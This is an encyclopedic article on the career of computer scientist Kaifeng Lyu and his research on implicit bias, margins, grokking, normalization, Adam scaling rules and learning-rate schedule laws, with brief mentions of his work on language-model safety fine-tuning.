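# Kaifeng Lyu: career and research in deep learning theory and AI safety

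## Who is Kaifeng Lyu, and how did the career unfold?

Kaifeng Lyu (吕凯风) is a computer scientist and assistant professor at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on the theory of how neural networks learn and on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studied at IIIS as an undergraduate, then took a doctorate at Princeton University under the theorist Sanjeev Arora. He held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley, before returning to IIIS.

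Most of Lyu's papers combine proofs with experiments. He describes this as a principle: "a good theory should come from practice and be able to advance practice." For him, that practice is training neural networks, which engineers still do with a good deal of guesswork.

### The ideas behind the research

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that make the function give good answers on a set of examples. The *training loss* is the number that measures the network's error on those examples, and training tries to reduce it. The standard method is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. One step looks like this:

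θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ denotes the parameters, L the training loss and ∇L its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The minus sign makes the step go downhill. The *learning rate* η sets the size of each step. Training takes too long if η is very small, but if it is very large, the steps overshoot and the loss may even grow.

Lyu's doctoral thesis and much of his work since 2019 are about *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. A large network has many such solutions, just as many curves can pass through the same ten points, and some do much better than others on new data. The bias comes from the training method itself, not from a preference written into the training loss, and a small change in the setup can alter it.

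Language models are also neural networks, and developers train them in stages. A model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, such as answering a company's customers. *Safety alignment* is training that makes the model refuse harmful requests while remaining helpful on others. Later fine-tuning can weaken that safety training, even when the new data look harmless. Lyu connects this problem to machine learning more generally, where training usually improves a model's average performance but safety failures can show up in extreme cases.

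### A contest website and the Yao Class

Before any of this research, Lyu founded the Universal Online Judge (UOJ) in 2014, a website that runs contestants' programs on test cases and scores them automatically. Young programmers in China use such sites to prepare for the Olympiad in Informatics, the school-level programming competition. UOJ was running by 24 October 2014, when Lyu posted a guide to the site's blogs, *UOJ博客使用教程*, under the username vfleaking. He received his bachelor's degree in 2019, so he most likely started the site before university.

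Lyu was still working on UOJ as a doctoral student. In March 2022 he released a large update, *2022.03.23 最新版本* (2022) ("latest version"), which restructured the core code and fixed many bugs. The code is available under the permissive MIT licence. In UOJ's repository, *Universal Online Judge*, the maintainers recommend a separate community edition to people who want to run their own judge. A user named Crysfly (2025) advertised a series of four-hour rounds with three problems each in *【UOJ Round】系列赛事*. The post is promotional, but it suggests that UOJ was still active and running contests eleven years after its founding.

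At Tsinghua, Lyu joined the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate computer science programme within IIIS. It is named after Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and later left a professorship at Princeton for Tsinghua, where he founded IIIS. The programme strongly emphasises theory, and its students often begin research before they graduate. Lyu's undergraduate adviser was Jian Li, an IIIS faculty member.

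### Undergraduate research

The earliest paper on Lyu's publication list, *Learning Gradient Descent* (Lv, Jiang and Li, 2017), is an engineering paper about training neural networks, with hardly any theorems. Lyu signed it "Kaifeng Lv", another spelling of the surname, and shared first authorship with Shunhua Jiang. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. People normally design these rules by hand and then spend a long time tuning the learning rate. Lv, Jiang and Li trained a small neural network to act as the optimizer for other networks.

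Researchers at DeepMind had built an optimizer of this kind a year earlier, but it did badly when the network in training used a different activation function (the simple nonlinear rule inside each unit) from the one in the practice problems. It also broke down on long runs, where the loss rose sharply. Lv and colleagues traced part of the trouble to step sizes. For the function f(θ) = λ‖θ‖², a learning rate of exactly 1/(2λ) reaches the minimum in one step, so an optimizer trained on only one value of λ may learn to use that step size every time and then do poorly on other values. Their remedy, Random Scaling, was to multiply each parameter by a new random factor in every round of practice. No single step size works across all those rounds, so the optimizer has to find a suitable one from the gradients as it goes. They also added a simple bowl-shaped function to each practice problem so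 that the optimizer could quickly learn the basics of gradient descent.

The optimizer, RNNprop, was trained on only 100 steps of training for an image classifier with 20 hidden units, but it worked for several thousand steps and on deeper networks of several types. Over 10,000 steps on the original classifier, it continued to lower the loss but finished slightly behind some hand-designed methods with carefully chosen learning rates. The paper shows that Lyu was already studying how step size affects training, which he later analyzed mathematically.

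Two of Lyu's papers from 2018 are in theoretical computer science and don't involve neural networks. In *Fine-grained Complexity Meets IP = PSPACE*, Chen, Goldwasser and colleagues (2018) asked whether certain problems are easier to solve approximately than exactly. One such problem is to take two collections of strings and find the pair, one string from each, with the longest common subsequence (the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order). They proved that an algorithm that gets within a constant factor of the best answer would yield an exact algorithm that is almost as fast. The proof uses ideas from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Lyu did most of his share of the work while visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

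The other paper is about finding the widest path from one point in a network to every other point, where a path's width is the capacity of its narrowest link. For n points and m links, the best earlier method took time proportional to m + n log n. It visits the points in order of path width, which amounts to sorting them, and many thought the time needed for sorting was a barrier. Duan, Lyu and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Source Bottleneck Path Algorithm Faster than Sorting for Sparse Graphs*, reduced the expected time to the order of m√(log n), which is faster when the network has few links for its size. Their algorithm sorts only a random sample of links, uses the sample to divide the points into bands of similar path width, and repeats the procedure inside each band.

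Lyu's move into deep learning theory also dates from 2018, when he visited Princeton. In *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), Arora, his then doctoral student Zhiyuan Li, and Lyu studied batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network. They gave a mathematical reason why it makes training less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. Lyu listed Tsinghua as his affiliation, with a note about the visit, so the collaboration began before his doctorate.

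A year later came the first of his widely known results, again with Jian Li and again from Tsinghua. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a theorem about where gradient descent heads once a network already classifies all its training data correctly. (The margin is, roughly, how clearly the network gets its hardest training example right.)

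### Princeton

Lyu received a B.Eng. in 2019 and a PhD from Princeton in 2024. The PhD thesis is titled "Implicit Bias in Deep Learning Optimization: A Mathematical Examination". Princeton scheduled the final public oral (FPO) for 9 August 2024, according to the university's *Kaifeng Lyu FPO* (2024). The examiners were Arora, Elad Hazan and Chi Jin, and the readers were Danqi Chen and Jason Lee.

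The thesis has two parts. One covers the solutions that gradient descent reaches even when the loss has no added term favouring simple ones, and its results hold even for infinitely small steps. The other covers the effect of the finite steps used in real training, which often seem to help a network perform better on new data. It also gives a practical rule for adjusting training settings when an engineer changes the number of examples in each step.

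Lyu broadened his research during his PhD, working with other groups on training across many machines and on faster text generation. Towards the end, he turned to language-model safety. In 2024 he, Haoyu Zhao and Xinran Gu were joint first authors of a paper on keeping a model safe when it is fine-tuned, with Arora as the senior author.

### Berkeley and Tsinghua

After Princeton, Lyu went to the Simons Institute as a postdoctoral research fellow and then returned to IIIS. Neither Tsinghua University nor Lyu's homepage lists dates for the fellowship or the appointment. However, during the last year of Lyu's PhD, Tsinghua announced that he would join as an assistant professor in the fall of 2025, and he taught a course there that term. The fellowship therefore probably fell between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2025.

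That first course was "Large Language Models from Scratch: Theory and Practice". In spring 2026 he taught "Mathematics for Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence". Tsinghua University lists five doctoral students in his research group: Haodong Wen and Kexian Tang, who started in 2025; Jinhan Li and Tingkai Yan, who started in 2026; and Huaijie Wang, who began a doctorate in 2023 and moved to the group in 2026. Lyu also advises one master's student, Rui Chen, jointly with his IIIS colleague Shuran Zheng. Two undergraduates who worked with Lyu earlier, Xingyu Dang and Kaiyue Wen, went on to doctoral study at Princeton and Stanford.

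Some of these students coauthored papers with Lyu before or soon after they joined. Haodong Wen coauthored four of Lyu's papers, including studies of how the learning rate should change over a training run. On this newer work, Lyu tends to appear at or near the end of the author list, where machine learning papers usually place the supervisor.

### Collaborators and credit

Almost all of Lyu's papers have several authors. Lyu's publication list gives them in order of contribution by default, with an asterisk for equal contributors. Four of the papers use alphabetical order instead, as theorists often do, so their author order doesn't show who did what. These are the two from theoretical computer science, the one on batch normalization, and a later one on matrix factorization. The list dates from around the start of 2026 and has 32 conference papers, with Lyu as first author or equal first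 author on thirteen.

Jian Li advised Lyu's undergraduate work, and the two proved the 2019 theorem without other coauthors. They returned to implicit bias in a later paper on why small changes to the input easily fool trained networks. Arora supervised the thesis and coauthored ten of the listed papers, from the one on batch normalization to the one on safe fine-tuning.

Zhiyuan Li finished the Yao Class in 2017, two years before Lyu, and then studied under Arora at Princeton until 2022. Li's CV has nine papers with Lyu between 2019 and 2025, more than half of them with Arora as well. Li and Lyu are equal contributors on two, from 2020 and 2021, and Lyu is the first author and Li the second on another, from 2022. None of these papers has a detailed account of who proved what, so the results on normalization and implicit bias are best treated as joint work. Li became an assistant professor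 at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and in October 2026 announced a leave at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Lyu's other frequent collaborator is Xinran Gu. They share first authorship on four papers, two about training across many machines, one about mixing training data from different sources, and one about safe fine-tuning.

### Honours and service

Lyu's best-known honour is an Outstanding Paper Award from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. The winning paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. It has eight authors, with Xiangyu Qi first and Lyu third, so the award is a poor measure of Lyu's individual contribution. Tsinghua calls it a "Best Paper Award", but ICLR (2025) called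 it "Outstanding Paper" and gave it to three papers, with honourable mentions for three more. The committee started with 36 candidates that had very high review scores or a recommendation from the area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of submissions. It then ranked the finalists on criteria such as theoretical insight and experimental rigour.

Conferences also choose a small share of papers for a talk, called an oral presentation, while most authors present a poster. Lyu lists four orals at main conferences, each given to fewer than 2% of papers. They were for the 2019 theorem with Jian Li, a paper on methods for explaining a network's decisions, the ICLR prize-winner, and a recent study of learning rates and data order in language-model training. The 2019 theorem is the best evidence of Lyu's own work, since he was the paper's first author and had only one coauthor.

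Lyu has been an area chair for NeurIPS in 2025 and ICLR in 2026. He also co-organized the first two workshops on the Mathematics of Modern Machine Learning, at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, with Zhiyuan Li and others.

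## What does gradient descent prefer among solutions that fit the data?

By 2018, researchers had worked out the implicit bias of gradient descent for the simplest classifiers. Daniel Soudry and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or a flat surface. They proved that gradient descent converges to the separator farthest from its nearest training example, even though the loss has no term that rewards this distance. Lyu and Li proved a weaker form of this result for deep networks.

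### The margin of a network

Suppose a network sorts each input x into one of two classes, +1 or −1, according to the sign of its output Φ(θ; x). For a training example with input xₙ and label yₙ, the product qₙ(θ) = yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) is positive if the answer is right, and a larger value means a clearer answer. The *margin* is the smallest of these products over all training examples.

On its own, the margin is a poor measure, because a network can increase it simply by scaling up its parameters. Lyu and Li therefore worked with *homogeneous* networks, where scaling has a simple effect. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L:

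Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x)

L now denotes the order, and ℒ denotes the training loss. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (constants added inside each unit) after the first layer, and its order is the number of layers.

Doubling the parameters of a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its margin by eight without changing a single answer. The *normalized margin* removes this effect. It divides the margin by the parameter norm ‖θ‖, the length of θ as a vector, raised to the power L:

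γ(θ) = minₙ qₙ(θ) / ‖θ‖^L

It depends only on the direction of θ, so it gives a fair comparison between large and small parameters.

### The theorem

Lyu and Li assume that the network is homogeneous and that the loss falls exponentially, as in ℒ = Σ e^(−qₙ), where qₙ measures how clearly the network favors the correct answer on example n. The usual classification losses meet this condition. They also assume that training has brought ℒ below 1 by some time t₀. Every term in the sum is then below 1, so every qₙ is positive and the network classifies all its training examples correctly. The theorem covers only what happens after t₀, not how training reaches that point.

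The proof is simplest for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It uses a smoothed margin:

γ̃(θ) = log(1/ℒ(θ)) / ‖θ‖^L

The smoothed margin never exceeds the normalized margin and, with N training examples, is at most log N / ‖θ‖^L below it. After t₀ the smoothed margin never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of θ changes. The loss tends to zero and the norm to infinity, so the gap between the two margins vanishes. The normalized margin may decrease temporarily, but it trends upward overall.

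Lyu and Li also characterize the direction in which θ ends up. Finding the largest normalized margin is equivalent to this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ(θ) ≥ 1 for every n

They prove that any limiting direction of θ, suitably rescaled, satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem. These are the counterpart, for problems with constraints, of the rule that the ground is level at the top of a hill. Here they require

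θ = Σ λₙ ∇qₙ(θ), with every λₙ ≥ 0

and λₙ = 0 for any example with qₙ > 1. Only the hardest examples, those with the smallest qₙ, therefore determine the final direction.

A model with two parameters makes this concrete. Let the output be a·b·x, with a single training example x = 1 whose label is +1, and use the exponential loss. The order is 2, the loss is e^(−ab), and the normalized margin is ab/(a² + b²), which is at most 0.5 and equals 0.5 when a = b. At the starting point (a, b) = (3, 1), the loss is about 0.05 and the normalized margin is 3/10 = 0.30. Gradient flow follows

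da/dt = b e^(−ab), db/dt = a e^(−ab)

so a² − b² keeps its initial value of 8. That fixed difference matters less and less as both parameters grow. When b = 10, a is about 10.39 and the normalized margin is about 0.4996. Gradient flow has made the parameters nearly equal even though the loss has no term that rewards equality. It is extremely slow, however, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. The margin reaches 0.433, at b = 2, after about 70 units of time, but b = 10 takes more than 10^42.

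### Why the smoothed margin grows

The general proof splits the motion of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Taking logarithms gives

log γ̃ = log log(1/ℒ) − L log‖θ‖

Lengthening θ makes the last term count for more, which pulls the smoothed margin down, but it also reduces the loss, which pushes the margin up. Homogeneity gives an exact formula for the lengthening:

½ d‖θ‖²/dt = L Σ e^(−qₙ) qₙ ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ)

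Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of θ, and both parts of the motion contribute to that speed. Lyu and Li combine these facts to show that the drop in loss from lengthening at least makes up for the larger norm. Any turning is an additional gain. With θ̂ for the direction of θ, the result is

d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ L ‖dθ̂/dt‖² / (d(log‖θ‖)/dt) ≥ 0

The KKT result follows from the same inequality. The smoothed margin has an upper limit, so θ can't keep changing direction quickly relative to its growth. At the many moments when its direction hardly changes, θ almost satisfies the KKT conditions.

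### How much the theorem assumes

Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, independently reached a KKT result for smooth homogeneous models, but they assumed much of what Lyu and Li prove. They assumed that the loss goes to zero, that the parameters converge in direction, that the relative sizes of the losses on different examples converge, and that the gradients for the hardest examples are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). Lyu and Li assume only that the loss falls below the threshold. Their result for gradient flow also covers ReLU networks, which are not smooth. Their version for gradient descent with finite steps requires a smooth network and a suitable learning rate, so it does not cover ReLU networks as engineers train them in practice.

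Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever instead of converging, so they state their theorem in terms of limiting directions, in the plural. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled out such behaviour for homogeneous networks made of standard components by proving that the path of θ̂ has finite length. The direction therefore converges, and so do the normalized outputs.

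### Does a larger margin help?

Lyu and Li tested the theorem on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with a small image-recognition network. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted all the training images after about 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The normalized margin kept rising after that, but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. It reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to compensate for the shrinking gradient. Both figures divide the margin by the product of the layers' norms, not by ‖θ‖^L. The margin also grew in a version with bias terms in every layer, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

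This experiment gives little support to the several theories that link a larger margin to better performance on new data. Under the loss-based schedule, the margin grew about twentyfold between epoch 38 and epoch 10,000, while accuracy on test images fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. The network did become harder to fool with small changes to the images, though the gains after epoch 935 were small or absent for some sizes of change. Lyu and Li left open the question of why margin and test accuracy did not improve together.

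### When gradient descent finds the largest margin

The main limit of the theorem is that the KKT conditions don't guarantee the largest margin. They can also hold at local maxima with smaller margins and at saddle points. Linear classifiers have no such points, but deep networks can have many. The word "maximizes" in the title therefore overstates the result.

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) analyzed a network simple enough to follow throughout training. It has two layers and Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. They assumed that a linear classifier can separate the data and that the data are symmetric, meaning that for every example x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. Under some technical conditions, gradient flow from very small random parameters then reaches the largest possible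 margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is the number of hidden units. With 11 hidden units, this lower bound is above 99.9%.

While the weights are near zero, every hidden unit's weights grow fastest along the same line, given by the average of yₙxₙ, so each unit soon points in one of the two directions along it. The network then behaves almost as if it had only two units, which turn towards the best linear separator. It ends up as a linear classifier, although it could represent far more complicated boundaries. This is an extreme case of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple functions first.

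The same paper also shows that gradient flow does not always reach the largest margin, even in two-layer networks. Adding three well-chosen examples to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow from small parameters end at a linear classifier, although a nonlinear one would have a larger margin. On symmetric data, the simplest solution also has the largest margin, so the positive result can't show whether simplicity or margin matters more. When the three added examples make the simplest and largest-margin solutions differ, gradient flow ends at the simplest one.

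### Grokking

The 2019 theorem concerns late training, and the bias early in training can be quite different. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) used this difference to explain *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later, and suddenly, does well on new data. They reproduced grokking by training a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 97, which works like addition on a clock with 97 hours, using 40% of all possible pairs. Within a million steps, the network got all the training pairs right but did little better than guessing on the rest. After roughly ten times as many steps, its accuracy on the rest jumped to 100%.

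The explanation depends on a large scale α for the initial parameters and a small amount λ of weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks them. When a homogeneous network's parameters are very large, a tiny change in their direction changes the output a great deal, so the network can fit its training data while that direction barely changes. At this stage it acts as a *kernel* predictor, in effect a linear model whose features hardly change during training. Networks in this regime don't learn good features and tend to do poorly on new data in practice, as Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) note in their survey *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*.

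Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the norm roughly in proportion to αe^(−λt). Around time (1/λ) log α, the parameters are no longer large enough to fit the data with tiny changes in direction, so their direction has to change substantially. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any small constant c, the network is still close to the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log α but has approached a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem by (1 + c)(1/λ) log α. The delay is long because of the factor 1/λ, and the change looks sudden because it takes only a small fraction of that time. No one had previously proved that grokking occurs in a neural network.

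If this account is right, the solution reached late in training need not be better than the early one. The team built a classification task that suits the early bias, with 32 training examples. A simple network reached 100% test accuracy and then, with more training, fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. The team named this "misgrokking". They predicted it before they looked for it, which makes it good evidence for the theory. The proofs require smooth networks, so strictly speaking they don't cover the ReLU network in the addition experiment. That network also learned to generalize without weight decay, only less abruptly, so the proposed mechanism is probably not the only one.

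### Why accurate networks can be fragile

Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an accurate network give the wrong answer. A large normalized margin doesn't rule this out, because it is measured relative to the size of the parameters, while fragility depends on how far an input has to move before the answer changes. *Feature Averaging* (2024), by joint first authors Binghui Li and Zhixuan Pan, followed by Lyu and Jian Li, traced part of the problem to implicit bias.

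They studied d-dimensional data that fall into k clusters, with several clusters in each of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and each has length √d. A network with one hidden unit for each cluster could withstand any change to an input up to a size proportional to √d. Gradient descent from small parameters instead gives all the units for a class nearly the same weights, an average of that class's cluster centres. The resulting network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but the average overlaps only weakly with any one cluster, so a shift against it of size proportional to √(d/k) is enough to flip almost every answer. With 100 clusters, that shift is roughly a tenth of the size that the network with one unit per cluster could withstand.

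In this setting, more detailed labels solve the problem. If the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent learns a separate feature for each cluster, and the network withstands changes of size proportional to √d. Li and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, with the digits grouped into odd and even, and on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories of small photographs they merged into two. On both, networks trained with all ten labels resisted attacks better than those trained with two. These experiments matter because the theorem's conditions are far from practice. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, and training changes only the first layer. The theorem doesn't contradict the gain in robustness that Lyu and Li saw with longer training, since a network can improve and still be much more fragile than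 necessary.

### Beyond homogeneous networks

Researchers have since extended the 2019 theorem to other training methods. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same margin and KKT framework to two optimizers common in language-model training. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a variant of gradient flow that measures distances between parameters differently.

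Relaxing the homogeneity assumption is harder. Many modern networks have bias terms or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and either can break the scaling rule. Lyu and Li left such networks as an open problem, as did Ji and Telgarsky. Cai, Zhou and colleagues solved it for a broad class of these networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025). They require only that the departure from exact homogeneity grow more slowly than the output. For example, if the two-parameter model above had output a·b·x + a·x, doubling the parameters would multiply the first term by four but the second only by two, so the first would eventually dominate.

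For such networks, Cai and colleagues proved that the normalized margin increases almost steadily and that the direction of θ converges. If the network is also differentiable, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a simplified network that keeps only the dominant terms. These results require the loss to first fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. With further smoothness conditions, the results also hold for gradient descent at any fixed learning rate, if the loss first becomes small enough for that rate.

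The extension covers many common activation functions and residual networks without batch normalization. It does not cover normalization layers or softmax attention, which sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token. Standard language models contain both, so the theorem does not apply to them.

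## What has Lyu found about the settings used to train large models?

The margin theorem holds even for infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite steps, and engineers have to choose their size, the number of examples in each, and the order in which the model sees its data. Lyu began studying these choices at Princeton, partly in image classifiers, and later studied similar questions for language models.

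### Weight decay and flat minima

Because normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant has no effect on its output. If this is true of all the parameters, then

ℒ(cθ) = ℒ(θ) for every c > 0

and the network is *scale-invariant*. Weight decay ought to be useless here, because shrinking the parameters doesn't change a single answer. In practice, it makes normalized networks more accurate on new data.

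Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, explained this through the shape of the loss. *Sharpness* is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, and a minimum with low sharpness is *flat*. Many researchers believe that networks at flat minima do better on new data, and several experiments support this. But doubling the parameters of a scale-invariant network divides the curvature by four, so rescaling can make any minimum look flat. Lyu and colleagues therefore used *spherical sharpness*, the sharpness after rescaling the parameters to length 1.

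Their explanation depends on how large a step can be before training becomes unstable. Suppose the loss along one direction is a simple bowl with curvature h, and the parameter is a distance x from the bottom. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηh)x, so the error grows with every step if η is above 2/h. If h = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the bottom in one step, 0.2 lands equally far from the bottom on the other side, and 0.21 lands 10% farther away.

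In a scale-invariant network, only the direction of the parameter vector θ affects the output, and the effective learning rate for that direction is roughly η/‖θ‖². Near a minimum, the gradients are small, so weight decay shrinks θ and the effective learning rate rises until it reaches 2 divided by the spherical sharpness. The parameters then bounce across the valley, and each pair of bounces moves them slightly along the valley floor towards a flatter region. Larger bounces produce larger gradients, which lengthen θ and lower the effective learning rate again, and this limits the bouncing.

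Lyu and colleagues proved that if the product of learning rate and weight decay is small enough, the direction of θ closely follows a path along which spherical sharpness decreases. This result depends on gradient descent taking finite steps. In linear regression with batch normalization, gradient flow can stop at any solution that fits the data, whereas gradient descent with weight decay continues to the flattest such solution, however small its learning rate. That solution is also the linear model with the smallest weights.

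The proof assumes a smooth loss, a starting point near a continuous set of minima, and gradient descent on the whole training set at every step. The team also trained an image-recognition network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. After about 680 steps, the network fitted all the training images and had a test accuracy of 69.1%. Test accuracy rose to 72.0% over roughly 47,000 further steps as spherical sharpness fell. Training then became unstable, but accuracy kept rising, to 84.3%. It reached only 66.4% without weight decay and 56.8% without normalization. Combining normalization with weight decay clearly matters, but most of the gain came after training became unstable, whereas the theorem describes only a slow, steady drift.

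### Changing the batch size

Each training step usually uses a *batch*, a random sample of the data. The batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to 1/√B for a batch of B examples. Large batches let developers split the work across many machines, but they reduce the noise, so other settings need to change. For ordinary gradient descent, engineers already had a rule of multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

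Researchers usually train language models with a different optimizer, Adam. It keeps running averages of the gradients, m, and of their squares, v, and changes each parameter by about η·m/(√v + ε). Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), Malladi, Lyu and colleagues worked out how to adjust all of these settings. They approximated training with a *stochastic differential equation* (SDE), which describes a continuous path with a steady drift and random jitter. If two combinations of settings lead to the same SDE, their training runs should behave alike on average.

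A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the true gradient is a constant g and the noise is much larger. Then √v is close to σ, and each step has a size of about

(η/σ)(g + σz) = (η/σ)g + ηz

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over k steps, the drift adds up to kηg/σ and the variance of the jitter to kη². A batch four times as large halves σ, and the run needs only a quarter as many steps to see the same number of examples. Doubling the learning rate keeps both totals the same:

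(k/4)(2η)/(σ/2) = kη/σ and (k/4)(2η)² = kη²

Ordinary gradient descent does not divide by σ, so the same calculation gives a learning rate four times as large.

The full SDE for Adam also contains the quantities (1 − β₁)/η², (1 − β₂)/η² and εη. Keeping them constant determines how to set β₁, β₂ and ε. The table applies the rule to a batch four times as large, starting from commonly used values.

| Setting | Rule for a batch κ times as large | Original batch | Four times the batch |
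|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | η√κ | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| β₁ | 1 − κ(1 − β₁) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| β₂ | 1 − κ(1 − β₂) | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ε | ε/√κ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Steps | k/κ | 100,000 | 25,000 |

With β₁ = 0.9, Adam averages gradients over roughly the last 10 steps. With β₁ = 0.6 and a batch four times as large, it averages over roughly the last 2.5 steps, which contain the same number of examples. Starting from β₁ = 0.9, the rule can be applied only up to ten times the original batch size, where β₁ reaches zero. Beyond that, β₁ would be negative.

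Other researchers had proposed a square-root rule for Adam, but their argument applied only near the end of training. Malladi and Lyu, the joint first authors, and their colleagues proved an approximation that holds for all of training after an initial phase. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, results at batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 differed by at most 3%. In larger tests, the gap was at most 1.5% in accuracy on image tasks and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of a language model's uncertainty about the next token.

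The guarantee weakens as the batch grows, because the bound on the error is proportional to (1 + κ)η². It also requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects to the derivation for RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam, because the rule changes the starting value of one of the SDE's variables and seems to be valid only near the end of training. The theorem assumes that both runs start from the same point, including that variable, so the first objection concerns its use in practice more than the proof. The second is more serious if the gradient is large compared with the noise early in training. Still, *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) also finds a regime consistent with the square-root rule.

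### Predicting the loss under a learning-rate schedule

Developers usually change the learning rate during a run, following a plan called a *schedule*. The popular cosine schedule lowers it along a smooth curve after a short warmup. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) instead holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. A large run can take months, so developers can't simply try many schedules and keep the best.

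Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, looked for a formula that predicts the whole loss curve for an untried schedule. Lyu was one of three corresponding authors. Their law is

ℒ(t) = L₀ + A·(S(t) + S_W)^(−α) − D(t)

where S(t) is the sum of all learning rates from the end of warmup to step t, and S_W is the sum during warmup. Without D(t), two runs with the same total would have the same loss. D(t) is the extra reduction from lowering the learning rate:

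D(t) = B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·[1 − (1 + Cηₖ^(−γ)Sₖ(t))^(−β)]

Here Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t. Each cut in the learning rate therefore lowers the loss in proportion to the size of the cut, but the loss falls gradually as training continues. The seven constants L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to two or three training runs.

The team fitted the law to runs of at most 24,000 steps and then predicted the loss of other runs, including some that were three times as long and some with schedules not in the fitting data. For models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, the average error in the loss was between 0.004 and 0.005. Changing the random seed moved the loss by about 0.001, so the predictions were close to the best possible. They were less accurate for long runs and high peak learning rates. The team's largest model had 1 billion parameters,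 far fewer than leading language models have.

Luo and colleagues also searched by computer for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The search found one much like WSD, although the fitting data included no WSD runs. In this schedule, the learning rate stays constant and then falls almost to zero, roughly as (1 − τ)^1.5, where τ is the fraction of the decay phase completed. In real runs, its final loss was more than 0.02 lower than cosine's, and it also beat carefully tuned versions of WSD. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), mainstream large-scale projects have recently adopted WSD itself.

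The search considered only schedules that never raise the learning rate after warmup, with the rest of the training method fixed, so a different method may do better. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, reports large improvements over WSD from an optimizer that needs no schedule.

The law is a fit to measurements. Luo and colleagues proved a similar formula only for a quadratic, or bowl-shaped, loss with random noise in the gradients and particular statistical patterns in the curvature and noise. In that model, the benefit of cutting the learning rate doesn't depend on its current value in the way that it does in real runs. The team suspects that changing the learning rate also changes the curvature around the parameters, as in Lyu's earlier work on normalization. The model can't reproduce this effect because the curvature of a quadratic loss is fixed.

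### How much a model learns from a small share of good data

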